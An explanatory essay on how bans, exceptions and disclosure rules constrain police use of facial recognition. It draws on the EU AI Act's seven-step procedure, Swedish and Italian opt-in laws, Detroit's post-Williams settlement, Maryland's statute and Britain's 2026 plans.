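Enforcing a ban requires information about breaches. Without public records laws, which helped expose officers' requests to other agencies, police in San Francisco and Austin might have seemed to obey their cities' bans perfectly. The chemical weapons treaty itself includes ways to find breaches, pairing its ban with declarations and inspections.

Disclosure rules need a consequence because embarrassment alone often isn't enough to change behavior. San Diego's council could cancel the city's licence-plate readers, but New York's disclosure law gave its council no power to cancel police tools.

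Both halves of the argument seem right, but they don't show that every ban needs a disclosure law about AI, or that every such law needs a ban. Ordinary records laws and discrimination laws can sometimes supply the missing half. Combining the strategies also leaves open what happens when the police don't do the paperwork. A ban with exceptions would forbid them to search, while a pure disclosure rule would let them search but still require them to file the form.

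### One search for a missing child

Suppose a nine-year-old girl disappears in Milan, and the police want to use the cameras at the central station to search for her face. The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition, with an exception for finding missing people. To use the exception, the police must complete seven steps.

1. **National law.** The exceptions have no effect until a member state passes a law that allows some or all of them. The state must send its rules to the European Commission within 30 days of adopting them.
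2. **Assessment and registration.** The police must assess how the system affects fundamental rights and enter it in the EU database, in the section closed to the public. In urgent cases they may register it afterwards, according to the text of Article 5 published by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm.
3. **A specific target.** Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of "the specifically targeted individual", in the copy of the Act that Prighter reproduces. They must also weigh the harm of not searching against the effects on everyone else.
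4. **Authorisation.** A court or an independent authority must approve the search and limit its duration, area and targets. In an emergency the police may start first, but artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website on the Act, shows that they must ask within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they have to stop and delete the results.
5. **A human check.** The police may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position on the basis of a match alone.
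6. **Notification.** The police must tell two national regulators, one for AI and one for data protection, about each use.
7. **Annual reports.** Those regulators report to the Commission each year, including how many requests the authorising bodies granted or refused. The Commission publishes the totals without sensitive operational details.

The emergency procedure doesn't waive the rights assessment, so a police force that wants to use live recognition when a child goes missing has to prepare the system in advance. The system is then also available for later requests, which may be less sympathetic.

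Authorisation will often come after the search has started, because the first hours matter most when a child is missing. The police may already have found the child before a judge reads the request. A refusal would still force them to delete the data, but a judge seems very unlikely to refuse authorisation for a search that found a missing child. Authorisation is probably a stronger check when the police want to extend a search that has produced nothing.

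Even a search for one person can have large effects on everyone else. If 200,000 people a day pass through the station, a 15-day search involves three million scans. With a hypothetical rate of one false alert per 100,000 scans, officers would approach about 30 people by mistake. The Act requires the police and the authorising body to consider the other people affected, but nobody in the procedure represents them.

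### Sweden and Italy opt in

Sweden allowed its police to use live facial recognition from 1 July 2026. The law covers imminent threats to life and physical safety, and suspects in crimes that can carry four years or more in prison. Its rule on missing people is narrower than the EU's. According to the Swedish parliament's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, the police may use it to look for a missing person only if they suspect that person is the victim of a crime, which would exclude a child who has simply wandered off.

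Italy's decree took effect on 30 September 2026, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* describes the version ministers approved in August, which covers missing people even when no crime is suspected. In Milan, the local police chief or another senior commander would request a search. The public prosecutor could authorise it for up to 15 days, with one 15-day extension, and would have to specify the area and the person sought. The police could compare faces only with a database created for that search.

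Both countries let a prosecutor give permission, which may not satisfy EU law. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that Estonian prosecutors were not independent enough to approve police access to phone records, because they directed the investigations. Italian prosecutors also direct investigations, though they belong to the judiciary, which counts in favour of their independence. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Real-time facial recognition*, an Italian parliamentary committee had proposed the broader word "magistrate" before the decree was final, but the government's text specified the public prosecutor.

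The August text also had a gap in its deletion rule. Police who searched without authorisation would have to delete the data, except for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". Italy's data protection authority had warned in July that this exception was too vague and wanted the law to specify when police could keep such data, but ministers left the wording general. If police can keep the results of an unauthorised search by finding another legal basis for them, a refusal of authorisation constrains them much less.

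More countries may follow. In Germany, a parliamentary committee approved a bill in July 2026 that would let the federal police use AI-based surveillance in real time, according to The Munich Eye's *German Federal Police Granted Expanded Surveillance Powers with New Legislation*. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) warned that the exceptions would differ between member states, and the Swedish and Italian rules on missing people already differ.

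The Swedish and Italian laws are both less than six months old, so no annual report can yet cover a full year of searches under either. Even a full year's figures will be hard to interpret. If prosecutors grant 40 requests out of 40, the police may be asking only in serious cases, or prosecutors may be approving any request they get. To tell which, readers would need to know how many searches found the person and how many produced false alerts, but Article 5 doesn't expressly require the reports to include those figures.

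The reports also depend on regulators who are ready to receive the notifications. Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* noted that many of the 27 member states had missed the deadline for naming a regulator.

### Detroit's rules after a wrongful arrest

Detroit allows face searches under conditions it adopted after its police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020. The city settled his lawsuit in June 2024, and the agreement is attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Officers may request a search only if they reasonably suspect it will help them investigate a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion.

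The rules also ban officers from using the software on live or recorded video, using it on mobile devices, or using it to assess anyone's immigration status. Officers may use a still from a video, so a detective can search for one suspect in a recording but can't run the software on everyone who walks past.

The most important conditions limit what police can do after a match. Facial recognition is good at finding people who look like the suspect. If police put an innocent person who resembles the suspect in a photo line-up, a witness may pick him for the same reason the software did, and one mistake then looks like two pieces of evidence. Detroit's officers now need independent evidence before they hold a line-up, and they can't arrest someone based only on a match and a line-up. The witness must have seen the suspect in person.

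These conditions matter because milder ones had failed. Detroit already had a policy that treated a match as only a tip, and Metro Times reports that wrongful arrests happened under that policy too. The ACLU of Maryland pointed out in a letter to the state's police that in most known wrongful arrests, officers had been warned not to rely on the match alone. Such a warning is a form of disclosure to officers, and it doesn't stop them from treating a lookalike as a suspect, but requiring other evidence for a warrant might.

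Detroit's settlement also shows how records make conditions enforceable. The police had to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a face search produced a lead and an arrest or warrant followed. They had to tell the prosecutor about any case that lacked independent evidence. They could do this because they had kept a log of requests. They must also send weekly figures to the civilian Board of Police Commissioners, and officers who misuse the software face dismissal.

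The rules have weak points. The department's own civil rights division carries out the audit, and the log wouldn't include a search that an officer arranged elsewhere. For new searches, the rules require the department to keep its audit trail for only one year, although the court can enforce the settlement until June 2028. After that date, the Board could approve looser rules.

Defendants are also less certain to hear about a search than they should be. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reported that the settlement requires police and prosecutors to tell defence lawyers when they used facial recognition as evidence. But under the police rules, the search reports go to the county prosecutor. A summary by the ACLU (2024), which represented Williams, notes only that prosecutors may pass the audit's findings to the defence.

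Maryland put similar conditions into a state law that took effect in October 2024. It limits face searches mainly to serious crimes, requires independent evidence to support a match, and makes prosecutors disclose the search to the defendant. The law covers every police force in the state and doesn't expire after four years. Disclosure also informs the person with the best reason to challenge a bad match, though only after the police have charged her.

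### Britain's plans

British police use live facial recognition far more freely than the EU's rule allows, and the government now wants a specific law for it. On 4 November 2026, after a public consultation, the government announced a new watchdog, independent testing for bias and a binding code of practice for the police, with a separate code for businesses. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that in extreme cases the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a police force that broke the rules from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the law will cover similar technologies and other public bodies, which should make it harder to evade by identifying people from their gait instead of their faces.

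The condition for using the cameras looks weak, though. The government says police should use them only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area, which is nearly always true of a busy city centre. The Milan police would have to name the girl they were looking for, while a British force could check everyone who walked past against a long list of wanted people.

William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan on 17 November. But in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, which safeguards Parliament would put in the law itself, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. The government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the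 details, but had already invested £11 million to triple the number of camera vans.

### Do the conditions preserve the benefits?

Defenders of regulated use say attaching conditions keeps most of the benefit and removes much of the risk. The Home Office's main example is Croydon, in south London, where fixed cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnapping. London's police also reported that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier.

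The arrests are a benefit, even if officers would have caught some of these people anyway. The fall in crime is weaker evidence because the Home Office gives no figure for a similar area without cameras. More importantly, the pilot took place before the new safeguards existed, so it supports the claim that the technology catches people but can't show whether the police would catch as many under stricter rules.

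At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their restrictions. Supporters of police facial recognition could cite those arrests, while opponents could object that police stopped the other 79 without finding a breach to arrest them for.

### Do exceptions grow?

Supporters of bans object that exceptions make the whole practice respectable and then expand. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, would rather close the EU's exceptions. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* points out that any member state can ban all live recognition by police and extend the ban to private companies.

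More countries are using the exceptions, as some governments had wanted from the start. An investigation described in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* found that France had led a campaign to weaken the ban for police and border agencies, with support from Italy, Sweden and several other countries. The ban might not have passed without such exceptions. Wider use of the exceptions is also different from adding new purposes to them, and when legislators reopened Article 5 in 2026, they added a prohibition.

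Italy offers better evidence for the prohibitionists, though the expansion of facial recognition there may bypass the ban rather than rely on its exceptions. IrpiMedia reports that a system at Rome's Olympic stadium could compare a suspect's face with every spectator's. The interior ministry suspended the system in 2025 after the data protection authority challenged it. The decree that ministers approved in August 2026 could provide the legal basis the system lacked.

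An Italian draft from June, described by Il Sole 24 Ore, would have let stadiums keep biometric data from their entrances for seven days. After a crime, the police could have searched the data, provided they waited long enough that the search "does not amount to real-time" identification. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) reports that in July the EU publicly reminded Italy that its police could use live recognition in only three situations, a limit that does not cover searches delayed long enough.

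In the United States, the live facial recognition alerts in New Orleans are the clearest case of police going beyond an exception. But exceptions don't inevitably expand, since Detroit's rules became stricter after police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams. He could demand the changes through a lawsuit, and a federal court could enforce them. People whose faces are scanned but not flagged rarely have a lawsuit or a court order to protect them.

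The use of live facial recognition can also grow without a ban or a specific permission, as it has in Britain. By October 2026, the Home Office had published a policy for using it in administrative immigration enforcement, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, criticised the expansion. The3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in immigration records could lead officers to stop people who have the right to be there. An accurate face match wouldn't prevent that, because the mistake would be in the record.

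Britain had no such ban, so an exception to one can't have caused that expansion. But the expansion suggests that prohibitionists are right to worry about new purposes, and that a general test such as "proportionate" may not keep those purposes out. Detroit's rule on immigration is easier to apply, because an officer who uses the software to check someone's status has broken it, whatever the reason.
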